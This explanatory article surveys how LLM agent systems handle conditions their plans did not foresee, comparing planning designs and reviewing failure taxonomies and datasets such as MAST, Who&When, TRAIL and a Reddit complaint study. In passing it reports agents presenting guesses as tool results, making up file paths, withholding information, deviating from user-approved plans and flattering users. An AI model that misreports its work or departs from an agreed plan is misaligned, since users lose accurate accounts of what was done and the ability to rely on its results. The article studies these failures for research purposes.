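# Plan breakdowns in LLM multi-agent and plan-then-execute systems

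## What is a plan breakdown, and which systems can have one?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. Developers connect it to tools so that its output can start a database search or click a link on a web page. For longer jobs, many systems use one call to the model to write a plan and other calls to carry it out. The plan can only draw on information available when it is written. An *unplanned condition* is a situation that comes up during execution and that the plan doesn't cover, such as a web page that has moved or a user who changes their mind. A *plan breakdown* occurs when an unplanned condition means that the plan as written can no longer reach the goal, whether or not the system detects it.

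Some unplanned conditions are harmless. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone and, in one variant, sent them irrelevant emails while they worked. A plan for changing a calendar entry doesn't need a step for these emails, because the agent can ignore them and finish as planned. An error from the calendar itself, however, can stop the agent from completing the plan.

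### Inside an agent run

An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Usually the action is a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to run it on. Surrounding software, not the model, runs the tool and returns the result as text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave its agent three actions for answering questions with Wikipedia. A search returned the first five sentences of a named page, or five similar names if the page did not exist. A lookup returned the next sentence containing a given string, and a finish action submitted the answer. A run consisted of these calls, with the model's written reasoning in between.

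The *context* is everything the model can read when it chooses its next action. Yao and colleagues write it as $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation (a result that came back) and each $a$ is an action. The agent is then a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given the context. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that commercial model services keep no memory between calls, so the software has to send the entire history again every time.

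An *orchestrator* is the model call that splits a task into parts and assigns them. A *subagent* is a separate model call, with its own context, that carries out one part. The same model often fills both roles, as it did when Froger and colleagues tested agents working together. In Microsoft's Magentic-One system, an orchestrator directs a web-browsing agent, among others. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compares this arrangement to telephone technical support, where one person knows what to do but cannot touch the page, and depends on the other to click and to describe the screen. The weakness is that the orchestrator learns of something unexpected only if the subagent reports it. A subagent may also send a *revision request*, which is a message asking for a different task, other tools, more context or a bigger budget.

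A run's *trace* is its full record, including all messages, tool calls and results. Researchers can use traces to check whether an agent ran into a problem and whether it mentioned the problem afterwards.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates the agent (the model and its prompting) from the *harness* (the surrounding software, including the control loop, retry rules and handling of subagents). This use of "agent" is narrower than the one above, but the distinction is useful for plan breakdowns because in many systems a rule in the harness determines whether the model receives a result before the next step runs.

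### Three designs

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, summarize the main designs in three short formulas, where $q$ is the user's question, $a_i$ the $i$-th tool call, $o_i$ its result and $\pi$ the model. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", since a model's output can vary between runs.

In *interleaved replanning* the model picks one tool call, the software runs it, and the model reads the result before picking the next:

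$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

ReAct is the standard example of an agent that doesn't have to follow a full plan. Yao and colleagues motivate it with a cook who discovers halfway through that there is no salt and uses soy sauce and pepper instead. The agent's written reasoning still often contains a plan ("I need to search x, find y, then find z"), and nothing in the design prevents the agent from sticking to that plan when it no longer fits.

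*Plan-then-execute* draws the whole plan, all $T$ calls of it, from the question alone:

$$\mathcal{P} = (a_1, \dots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$$

The software then works through the calls without consulting the planner again. Later steps often need results that do not exist yet, so the planner writes placeholders for them. ReWOO is a nearly pure example of this design. Its Planner writes the plan, its Worker runs the tools and fills in the placeholders, and its Solver reads the plan and evidence together and writes the answer. The Solver cannot order another step. Xu and colleagues report better results when the prompt tells the Solver to use the plan and evidence "with caution", which they attribute to its ability to compensate for some earlier failures.

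Systems give up feedback to reduce the amount of text they send to the model. Xu and colleagues calculate that an interleaved run of $k$ steps sends the question, instructions and worked examples $k$ times, and resends the text of step $j$ $k-j$ times, so the total step text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO sends the question and instructions twice and each step's plan and result once.

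*Replanning on demand* sits between the two. The model writes a full plan first, and the harness asks for a new one only when a set trigger occurs, such as a failure at step $k$:

$$\mathcal{P}' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_k, o_k)$$

Otani and colleagues use the simplest trigger in common use: a tool call that returns no valid result. Magentic-One has a slower one. At each round its orchestrator answers five questions, among them whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. A counter goes up when the answers are bad, and once it passes two, the orchestrator works out what may have gone wrong and revises the plan. (Magentic-One is really a hybrid. The orchestrator chooses every next step as it goes, and Fourney and colleagues describe the plan as more of a hint than a set of orders.)

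The formulas for interleaved replanning and replanning on demand both take the question and every action and result so far as input. The same results are available in each design, but the designs use them at different times. An interleaved agent uses them after every step and an on-demand agent uses them when the trigger fires, while a plan-then-execute system never uses them to plan. Otani and colleagues therefore hypothesize that replanning on demand, given a suitable trigger, should do as well as interleaving with fewer model calls, and their results on question-answering tasks broadly support this.

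The equivalence holds for a given history, but in real systems, agents of different designs will often have taken different steps by the time they reach step $k$, and so will have different histories. It fails in Magentic-One, which clears every agent's context after each change of plan, so the subagents start again with whatever the orchestrator passes on. More importantly, the hypothesis depends entirely on the trigger.

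### One question, broken three ways

Otani and colleagues illustrate a plan with the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" For an agent with access to a database of facts, the plan has four steps:

1. Look up Google.
2. Look up Instagram.
3. From Instagram, follow the link to its parent company.
4. Compare the employee counts of the companies from steps 1 and 3, and return the one with more.

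Step 3 depends on step 2, and step 4 depends on steps 1 and 3. The plan's *depth*, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps (2, 3, 4), is 3. Its *breadth*, the number of steps divided by the depth, is 4/3. If every call works, all three designs reach the same answer.

Now suppose that step 4 queries the database for "employees", but the database's field is named "employee_counts", a mismatch that Otani and colleagues give as typical. The call returns an error. This is a *visible failure*, which replanning on demand can handle because the trigger fires at $k=4$ and the new plan needs only one corrected step. An interleaved agent also reads the error at that point. Under plan-then-execute, the error goes to the call that writes the final answer, where the model can report that the comparison failed or fill the gap from its general knowledge. If it presents that guess as what the database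 returned, the answer contains a *fabrication*, a result stated as fact that the system's tools did not support.

The tools determine whether the wrong field name breaks the plan. In the more forgiving of their two settings, Otani and colleagues had software match a wrong name to the nearest valid one. The plan then runs unchanged, and nobody upstream needs to know about the error.

A lookup that returns a wrong but plausible number is a harder case. Suppose the entry for Google has lost a digit. Step 4 finds a count for each company, compares them and returns Meta. This is a *silent failure* because no error is raised, and a trigger that fires only when a call has no valid result will miss it. The plan has still broken down, since running it as written yields the wrong company. An interleaved agent has one more chance than the others to catch the mistake, because the model reads the result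 of step 4 before it answers and might notice that the figure is odd. But if the tool returns only the name of the winning company, reading the result is little help.

Finally, the question may change midway. Suppose that after step 3 the user writes that they meant revenue, not staff. No call fails, so the plan continues and correctly answers the original question, which no longer matters. The formulas don't cover this case, because $q$ is fixed in all of them. The harness has to pass the new message to the model. Froger and colleagues' harness queues incoming notifications and inserts them before the next model call. That works well for an interleaved agent, which calls the model again after each step. An on-demand planner would get the message only after an unrelated failure, unless new messages also triggered replanning. In a plan-then-execute system, no model could receive it before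 the final answer.

Gaia2 contains similar tasks. In one, the agent has to arrange a property viewing with the user's friend Kaida and update the calendar if she replies with another property or time. Because the request already includes instructions for her reply, this is a milder test than one where the user changes the question without warning.

### Where the designs came from

Before ReAct appeared in October 2022, the usual way to get a model to reason was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps without access to anything outside its own text. ReAct let the model also take actions, such as searches, between thoughts. Yao and colleagues, who developed ReAct, read a sample of 50 failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They attributed 23% of the failures to searches that came back empty or useless, after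 which the model struggled to find another approach. Because the sample included only failed runs, this figure doesn't measure how often a useless search leads to failure.

Much of the work in 2023 instead put the plan first. In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, March 2023), ChatGPT turns a request into a list of tasks with their dependencies, picks a specialist model for each from the public collection on Hugging Face, has the models run, and writes up what they return. In May, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, replaced the familiar instruction to think step by step with one to devise a plan and then carry it out, to reduce the skipped steps they had found in 12 of 100 arithmetic problems. The model writes the plan and carries it out in one stretch of text, without tools. It can write a bad plan, but no result from outside can contradict it, so such a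 system, unlike ReWOO from the same month, cannot have a plan breakdown in the sense meant here.

Magentic-One followed in November 2024 with its orchestrator and specialist agents. *Magentic-UI* (2025) kept that structure and added a planning mode, in which the user and the orchestrator agree on a plan before execution starts. In 2025 and 2026, subagents became part of coding tools, in which a main agent assigns them parts of a programming job. These tools fit none of the three designs cleanly. Otani and colleagues observe that coding agents increasingly combine splitting the task up front with running tool calls in batches. They also find that these mixed systems rely largely on rules of thumb, and that little is known systematically about which cues should make an agent switch between the two ways of planning.

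### The benchmarks

Most experiments on these systems use a handful of shared test sets, and the choice of test set limits the kinds of surprise an agent can meet. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of household chores that an agent can play as a text game, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge. A failed action returns only "Nothing happens", so the agent knows it failed but not why. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a site's content. *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, and the agent has to resolve each one by editing the project's code. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are simple for people but require web browsing and other tools.

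In all of these, the task stays as it was at the start, and the agent is mostly surprised by things that were already there but that the planner did not know about. In Gaia2, by contrast, new events arrive while the agent works. Its 1,120 scenarios run on a simulated phone with twelve apps, and the clock keeps running while the model composes its next action, so a message can arrive after the model has decided what to do but before it acts. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform Gaia2 runs on, contrasts this with VendingBench, a simulated business in which time moves only when the agent acts and new events, such as customers' purchases, arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

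## What do the failure taxonomies find, and where do gaps in the plan appear in them?

A failure taxonomy is a list of named ways a run can go wrong. Researchers read traces, label each problem with a name from the list, and count the labels. They compare most later taxonomies for agent systems with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST has 14 categories, called modes, but none specifically for something the plan left out. Such omissions do occur in the traces, and the published examples show which modes they were assigned to instead.

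### The MAST study

Cemri and colleagues started without a list of failure types. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever seemed to go wrong until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. The traces came from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as CEO and programmer. HyperAgent has a planner that directs other agents to search, edit and run code. For AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the researchers built a system with a supervisor and one agent per app. AG2 is a toolkit for building agents, and the researchers used it on mathematics problems.

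Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. They reached a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds. (Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give.) By then they had spent about ten hours settling disagreements, so the figure shows that a trained team can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions identify the causes of failures.

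To label more traces than people could read, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77, or 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of its marks were right. The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems, the original five plus Magentic-One and OpenManus. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on different test sets, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

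### The 14 modes and their shares

| Group | Mode | What the annotator marks | Share of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | Breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8 |
| | Disobeying the role specification | Acts outside the assigned role | 1.5 |
| | Step repetition | Needlessly redoes a finished step | 15.7 |
| | Loss of conversation history | Falls back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8 |
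| | Unaware of termination conditions | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without reason | 2.2 |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | Proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8 |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the objective | 7.4 |
| | Information withholding | Has information that another agent needs and doesn't share it | 0.85 |
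| | Ignoring another agent's input | Disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9 |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | Reasons one way and acts another | 13.2 |
| Verification | Premature termination | Stops before the objective is met | 6.2 |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips some or all of the checking | 8.2 |
| | Incorrect verification | Checks, but checks badly | 9.1 |

These figures can't be shares of traces, although Cemri and colleagues describe them as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 traces. They sum to 100.05, even though one trace can carry many labels. The paper also gives separate counts for 400 of the traces, from systems running on two open models, and 327 of those contain step repetition. Those 327 alone would be 20% of all 1,642 traces, more than the 15.7% the table gives for step repetition.

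The 400 traces carry 1,887 labels, so step repetition makes up 17% of their labels but occurs in 82% of the traces. The 6.8% for failing to ask is also a share of labels, and the share of runs in which an agent guessed when it should have asked could be quite different.

The figures above come from the third version of the paper. Some accounts still follow an earlier version, which called the first group "specification issues". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, uses the older name.

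### Gaps in the plan under other names

When a subagent meets something its instructions don't cover, it might guess, which an annotator would mark as failing to ask for clarification. It might also drift from its task (derailment), try the same thing again (step repetition), or work out what is missing and not tell anyone (information withholding). These four modes make up 30.75% of the labels, but that figure doesn't estimate how many failures begin with a gap in the plan, because the modes also cover other things and some gaps fall outside them.

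Two of the published examples come from AppWorld. In one, the task was to give five stars to every song in the user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent needed an access token and asked the supervisor for it. The supervisor looked among the account passwords, and a password was used as the token. This failure is labeled as failing to ask for clarification, although the Spotify agent did ask. In the other example, a phone agent knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor, who didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. This failure is labeled as information withholding. In both runs, the supervisor assigned a task without knowing what logging in would require.

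A HyperAgent run on a bug in a plotting library shows the same thing. The planner proposed reproducing the bug first, but the agents couldn't, and they began taking unrelated steps, looking for something to edit. One agent came up with a fix but never sent it to the planner, which eventually decided to wait for the user. The run's labels are step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying the role specification. All three may be accurate, but none covers the plan's lack of a next step if the bug couldn't be reproduced.

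In an AG2 run, the agents received a problem about cutting ribbon for gift bows that lacked the numbers needed to solve it. Each time the assistant explained this, its partner replied with the same stock message telling it to continue. This failure is labeled "unaware of termination conditions", a fifth mode that accounts for 12.4% of all labels. The instructions had no step for handling a problem that couldn't be solved.

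Derailment, on the other hand, can happen when nothing unexpected has come up. In another AG2 run, the agents correctly worked out that John had spent $4,500 on goats and cows. They then calculated how much money he had left, which was not the question, and submitted $5,500.

MAST labels describe behavior. They don't record what the plan required when the behavior occurred or whether following it could still have reached the goal, and an annotator would need to know both to blame the plan. Even the category for breaking the task's requirements mixes several causes. Cemri and colleagues name the system's design, a poor user prompt, and the model's limits.

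One way to tell these apart is to improve the instructions and run the task again. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev. They asked it for a game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When they explicitly ruled out a fixed list, it used one anyway, so a gap in the instructions could explain only the first failure.

### The repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs in ChatDev. First they rewrote the role descriptions, because an agent in a more junior role had been ending discussions before the CEO agent agreed. Success on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. ChatDev normally goes through design, coding and testing once. The second repair let it repeat them until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, up to a maximum number of rounds. That version succeeded on 40.6% of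 the tasks.

The gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points come to three and five more working programs out of 32. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems on which ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the gains were 0.7 and 1.9 points. The second repair is still relevant here because it allows work to return to an earlier phase after a bad test result. This isn't full replanning, since the phases themselves stay the same.

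The AG2 repairs were tested on a larger set of 200 mathematics exercises, with six repetitions. With GPT-4, a rewritten prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new team of solver, coder and verifier reached 85.5%, which was not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, the prompt raised accuracy by 4.75 percentage points and the new team raised it by 4.58.

Cemri and colleagues describe the new prompt as more clearly structured, with an added section on verification. It also includes an instruction to return "None" when a problem has missing data, which the ribbon run needed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from filling a gap in the plan, but the researchers changed the whole prompt at once, so their results can't show how much.

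### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove these failures. They compare agent systems to organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. Their main evidence is that success rose when they changed the design and kept the model. This shows that design matters, but not how well a better model would do with the old design. Their traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period or earlier, so the question remains open for later models.

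In the counts for the two open models, step repetition and not knowing when to stop seem to depend mostly on the system. Under ChatDev, step repetition occurred in 96 of 100 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and in 97 of 100 with the much weaker CodeLlama-7b. Not knowing when to stop occurred in 94 of 100 Qwen runs under ChatDev and in only 3 under MetaGPT. Other failures differed sharply between the models. There were 133 cases of derailment in 200 CodeLlama runs and 9 in 200 Qwen runs, and cases of failing to ask for clarification fell from 31 with CodeLlama to 5 with Qwen.

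Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to newer models in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. Three of them co-wrote MAST, so this is not an independent check. They labelled 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent was built on the same software each time but used three different models.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
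| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall (%) | 75.5 | 28.6 | 12.4 |
| Distinct modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with loss of conversation history (%) | 0 | 7 | 24 |

Recall here is roughly the share of the true causes that the agent named. The strongest model had about half as many kinds of failure per failed run as the weakest, and one mode disappeared entirely. A better model therefore removes a good part of what MAST counts, at least for this agent. What remained with Gemini-3-Flash was mostly incorrect verification, which was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. It often found the right signals and stopped without checking them. That fits a weaker form of the conjecture, in which some modes outlast improvements in the model and checking is one of them. (Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another,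 so it is hard to say how much damage it does.)

In the same runs, an unplanned condition can also lead to a labelled failure. Roughly a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs contain derailment. Often, a tool call returns a minor error and the agent abandons the fault it was investigating to debug its own scripts. Step repetition is a poor sign of trouble in this work because it occurs in over 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs. An agent may need to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is stabilizing.

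### Separating the plan from its execution

Unlike MAST, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) has separate labels for agents that depart from the plan or their instructions and agents that misread the user's goal and so form a wrong plan. Annotators chose between the two by asking whether the plan itself was correct. They studied 170 failed runs and gave exactly one of nine labels to the first failure in each run from which the agents never recovered. Three annotators tested the scheme on 30 runs and agreed at an average kappa of 0.89.

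Barke and colleagues report percentages for each group of runs. Converted to counts, these percentages come to 41 runs that failed because an agent departed from its plan or instructions and 13 that failed because the plan was wrong. Taken at face value, these counts mean that execution went wrong about three times as often as planning.

But neither label fits well when a plan is sensible when the model writes it and breaks down later. The label for departing from the plan includes unplanned actions that violate it, so an agent that improvised around a gap in the plan and then failed could easily be given that label.

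Four other labels describe problems the agent ran into: missing information from the user, a request that no tool supports, a block by a safety or access rule, and a failed connection. Together they account for 45 of the 170 runs. Some of these runs are probably plan breakdowns, but the labels don't record whether the plan allowed for the problem.

In one group of runs in the dataset, from Microsoft's cloud-incident system Flash, agents follow a troubleshooting guide, which is close to pure plan-then-execute. None of the 42 failed Flash runs has the label for a wrong plan, while six failed on a connection problem. The wrong-plan label covers plans that an agent forms by misreading the goal, so a guide that didn't suit the incident would have no label of its own.

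### Blaming one agent and one step

A related line of work asks which agent caused a failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give this question a formal definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of agent $i$ at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, and let the later steps follow correctly from there. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The set of decisive errors is then

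$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}$$

and the one to blame is the earliest member of the set. An omission by the planner can qualify, provided that a better plan would have saved the run. Because the earliest error wins, the definition should even favor the planner in many plan breakdowns, since a more careful plan could often have included a fallback.

In practice, three experts judged from the logs which correction would have changed the outcome. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems, including Magentic-One. They spent about 84 hours on the annotations, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own. Under their guidelines, they had to choose a single agent first and then a step, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake. They therefore had to blame an agent even when a reasonable plan sent it to a page that no longer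 had the answer. In the Magentic-One logs, they most often blamed the web-browsing agent.

The annotators could sometimes tell these cases apart because they visited websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. But the labels record only an agent and a step, so the difference appears only in the written explanation, if at all.

Language models are poor at reproducing these judgments. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It was better at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but its accuracy was still only 14.2%, compared with an average of about 11.6% for picking a step at random. On the Magentic-One logs, which are up to 130 steps long, the best basic method found the right step 8.77% of the time.

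Later methods have improved on this, though the exact step remains hard to find. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a small model of 7 billion parameters, and many of their guesses on the Magentic-One logs were more than 30 steps off. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, improved on the previous best accuracy for the exact step by 3.45 points on those logs and 4.40 points on the shorter ones. Their method traces how an error passes from step to step and handles repetitive loops separately. It also has explicit rules for deciding whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out, and for telling an unclear instruction from a failure to follow a clear one. These rules are useful for debugging, but they are conventions and don't show how often plans are at fault.

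Some of the reference answers are also open to dispute. Barke and colleagues reexamined a run whose Who&When label attributes the loss to an early failure by the web-browsing agent. In their reading, the orchestrator recovered from that failure by switching to the agent that handles files, and the run was lost later because an agent made up a file path.

### Planning errors in TRAIL

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) mark every error in a trace instead of looking for the decisive one. They found 841 errors in 148 traces from a team of agents working on GAIA questions and a single agent working on SWE-bench. The planning and coordination branch of their taxonomy has four categories: losing track of context, repeating tool calls needlessly, deviating from the goal, and mismanaging the division into subtasks. They attribute goal deviation to poor recovery from distractions,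 such as a misconfigured environment. That is close to a plan breakdown, though they also count the model's hallucinations as distractions.

Bad formatting and failure to follow instructions account for 353 of the 841 errors, more than planning errors do. Deshpande and colleagues deliberately encouraged some of these by giving the SWE-bench agent extra rules, such as limits on output length. Errors from the surrounding system, such as a missing resource or a refused login, were rare.

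The annotators also rated each run's planning from 1 to 5, based on how well the agent planned, whether it carried out the tasks properly, and whether it chose a good alternative when the system returned an error. A low score could come from any of the three. The annotators did not check information outside the trace, so they could have accepted a plausible but wrong tool result as correct.

TRAIL is mainly used to test whether models can diagnose traces, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) still uses it this way. In the original tests, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the category right for 18.3% of errors on the GAIA traces and 5% on the SWE-bench traces. Some planning categories were among the hardest. For lost context, nearly every model had an F1 score of zero. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors a model finds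 with the share of its reports that are correct.) For mismanaged subtasks, all but one scored 0.08 or less. Goal deviation was easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.70, but OpenAI's o1 scored no more than 0.05. MAST also uses o1 as its annotator, so the annotator's overall kappa of 0.77 may hide weak performance on the failure modes most relevant to gaps in the plan, although o1 had MAST's own definitions and worked examples for that task.

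Albayaydh and colleagues also have a category for planning failures, which mostly covers plans that break requirements known from the start, such as a travel itinerary that meets each constraint separately but not all of them together. These failures differ from those caused by a condition that nobody knew about when the model wrote the plan.

### Recovery in debates between agents

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that discuss a question over several rounds before settling on an answer in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They classified 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and found a failure of recovery or correction in 94.9% of them. This high rate is unsurprising, since a group that ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct something.

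Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. A model labeled the errors without being told how each debate ended. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failed and the successful debates, and errors in using tools or evidence appeared in 38% and 39%, respectively. Failures of recovery appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. The successful groups made these basic mistakes about as often as the failed ones but were much more likely to correct them.

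The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, where agents hold on to a mistaken understanding of the question. It appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and further rounds of discussion often reinforced it. This is the closest equivalent in a debate to continuing with a broken plan, but an imperfect one, because no agent in these debates has to carry out steps that another has assigned. Pitre and colleagues warn that their data doesn't fully cover failures of planning and execution, or settings where agents work mainly through tools and files.

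## How often does execution meet something the plan left out?

No study described so far directly counts how often execution meets something the plan left out. A direct count would follow both successful and failed runs and record at each step whether something came up that the plan had no instruction for. The failure taxonomies start from things that went wrong, and their figures, such as the MAST shares, give each label's frequency relative to the others. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of user complaints, comparisons of model-written plans with human ones, failed actions on live websites, and signs of replanning. These measure different things, so it would make no sense to average them.

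### Complaints from users

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They defined 23 categories of ways agents let down the people who delegate work to them, then used a language model to apply the categories to all the posts. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

Two categories are about plans. In "execution deviation" (763 reports, 11.5% of the total), the agent departs from the expected course, often a plan the user has approved. In "environment adaptation failure" (35 reports, 0.5%), the agent doesn't adjust when circumstances change. Aviation researchers call this plan continuation error.

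Users complain about agents departing from an agreed plan about 22 times as often as they complain about agents sticking to an outdated one. The failures themselves may not occur in that ratio, because departures are much easier to report. A user who approved a plan can compare it with what the agent did. To report a failure to adapt, the user has to know that something changed during the run, and the agent's own summary may be the only account of that change.

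Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the results support this explanation. The easier participants found a kind of failure to notice, the more of them had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match). They also rated the less noticeable kinds as more serious.

People also forget failures they did notice. When asked for an example from memory, participants together came up with only 14 of the 23 categories, but after they read short scenarios, at least one person recognized each category. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. The ranking of categories on Reddit barely correlated with the ranking in the survey (0.03). The survey is rough, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Mittal and colleagues use the Reddit data only to identify which failures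 exist, not to estimate how common they are.

Their rules also excluded service outages and slow responses, which are relevant because they are unplanned conditions, and tasks that were too hard for the agent. Surprises that an agent handled well are probably missing too, because few users would complain about them.

Other cases probably fall under different categories. The largest category, with 15.4% of reports, covers agents that keep running without making progress, and some of these agents may be stuck on a broken plan. Some departures from the plan may also be attempts to work around a gap in it. The 0.5% is therefore best read as the share of complaints in which a user recognized the problem as a failure to adapt.

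### Steps missing from the plan

Another approach is to examine the plan before executing it. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote two plans for each task, one in plain language and one in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each step has explicit preconditions and effects. A language model then compared these with human plans, which consisted of the steps that experts had marked as essential.

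| | Plain-language plans (%) | Formal plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| Human steps matched in part | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Human steps split into smaller ones | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Model steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 15.4 |

The last row is a share of the model's steps, while the others are shares of the human steps. The human plans averaged 3.04 steps and the model's plain-language plans 5.51, so the average plain-language plan left out about 0.13 human steps and added 1.6. The model's formal plans averaged 4.39 steps, with about 0.07 missing and 0.7 added. Models seldom leave out a step that experts consider essential, and their plans more often include unnecessary steps.

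However, this is weak evidence about surprises, because the experts listed the steps a task requires and left out what might go wrong. A plan can match theirs perfectly and still have no instruction for a page that doesn't load.

Some of the surplus steps do deal with such cases. In one of the paper's examples, from a task about a video game walkthrough, the unmatched step has the agent try another search if it can't find a suitable walkthrough. A plan that prepares for trouble can thus score worse on this comparison than one that doesn't. Plans that the model revised after trying the site also matched the human plans less well, but agents completed more of the steps in them.

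Aghzal and colleagues also gave agents the human plans to carry out. The agents completed every step in only 38.5% of tasks, even though these plans have no missing steps by definition. Much of the shortfall came from the agents' trouble using web pages, so the shortfall doesn't measure how often they met surprises either.

### Failed actions on live websites

Nobody tampered with the websites in these experiments, so the failed actions occurred naturally. When GPT-5-nano went directly to a web address, it didn't reach a working page 32.0% of the time. Of all its actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page.

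Some of this came from the models rather than the websites. Aghzal and colleagues call the bad addresses hallucinated links, meaning the model made them up. The share of actions with no effect also varied by model on the same tasks, from 25.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are small ones from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

An agent's request for a made-up web address can still lead to an unplanned condition if the plan has no instruction for a page that doesn't exist. But a better agent would avoid this problem and still face real outages, so an error rate that combines the two is hard to apply to another system. Separate rates for calls that were wrong when made and correct calls that failed anyway would be more useful.

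The failure taxonomies don't give these rates. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports GAIA runs with live web access and mentions that unstable tools affect the results, but it doesn't give an error rate either.

### Replans and revision requests

Systems that replan on demand could provide a useful count, because the software can record each time replanning is triggered. Otani and colleagues let the agent replan up to eight times per question, but they describe replanning as "occasional" and give no count. They released their code but not their raw outputs, so getting a count would require rerunning the experiments.

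The amount of text the models read gives a rough idea of how many planning calls they made. On KQA Pro, a set of questions about a database of facts, every planning call starts with the same long prompt of tool descriptions and examples. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent that planned first read an average of 16,409 tokens (word pieces) per question. It had to make at least one planning call per question, so a single call uses at most about that many tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 43,719, which means more than two planning calls per question on average, unless the two models divide text into tokens very differently. The other two models averaged 18,140 and 21,144, much closer to Gemini.

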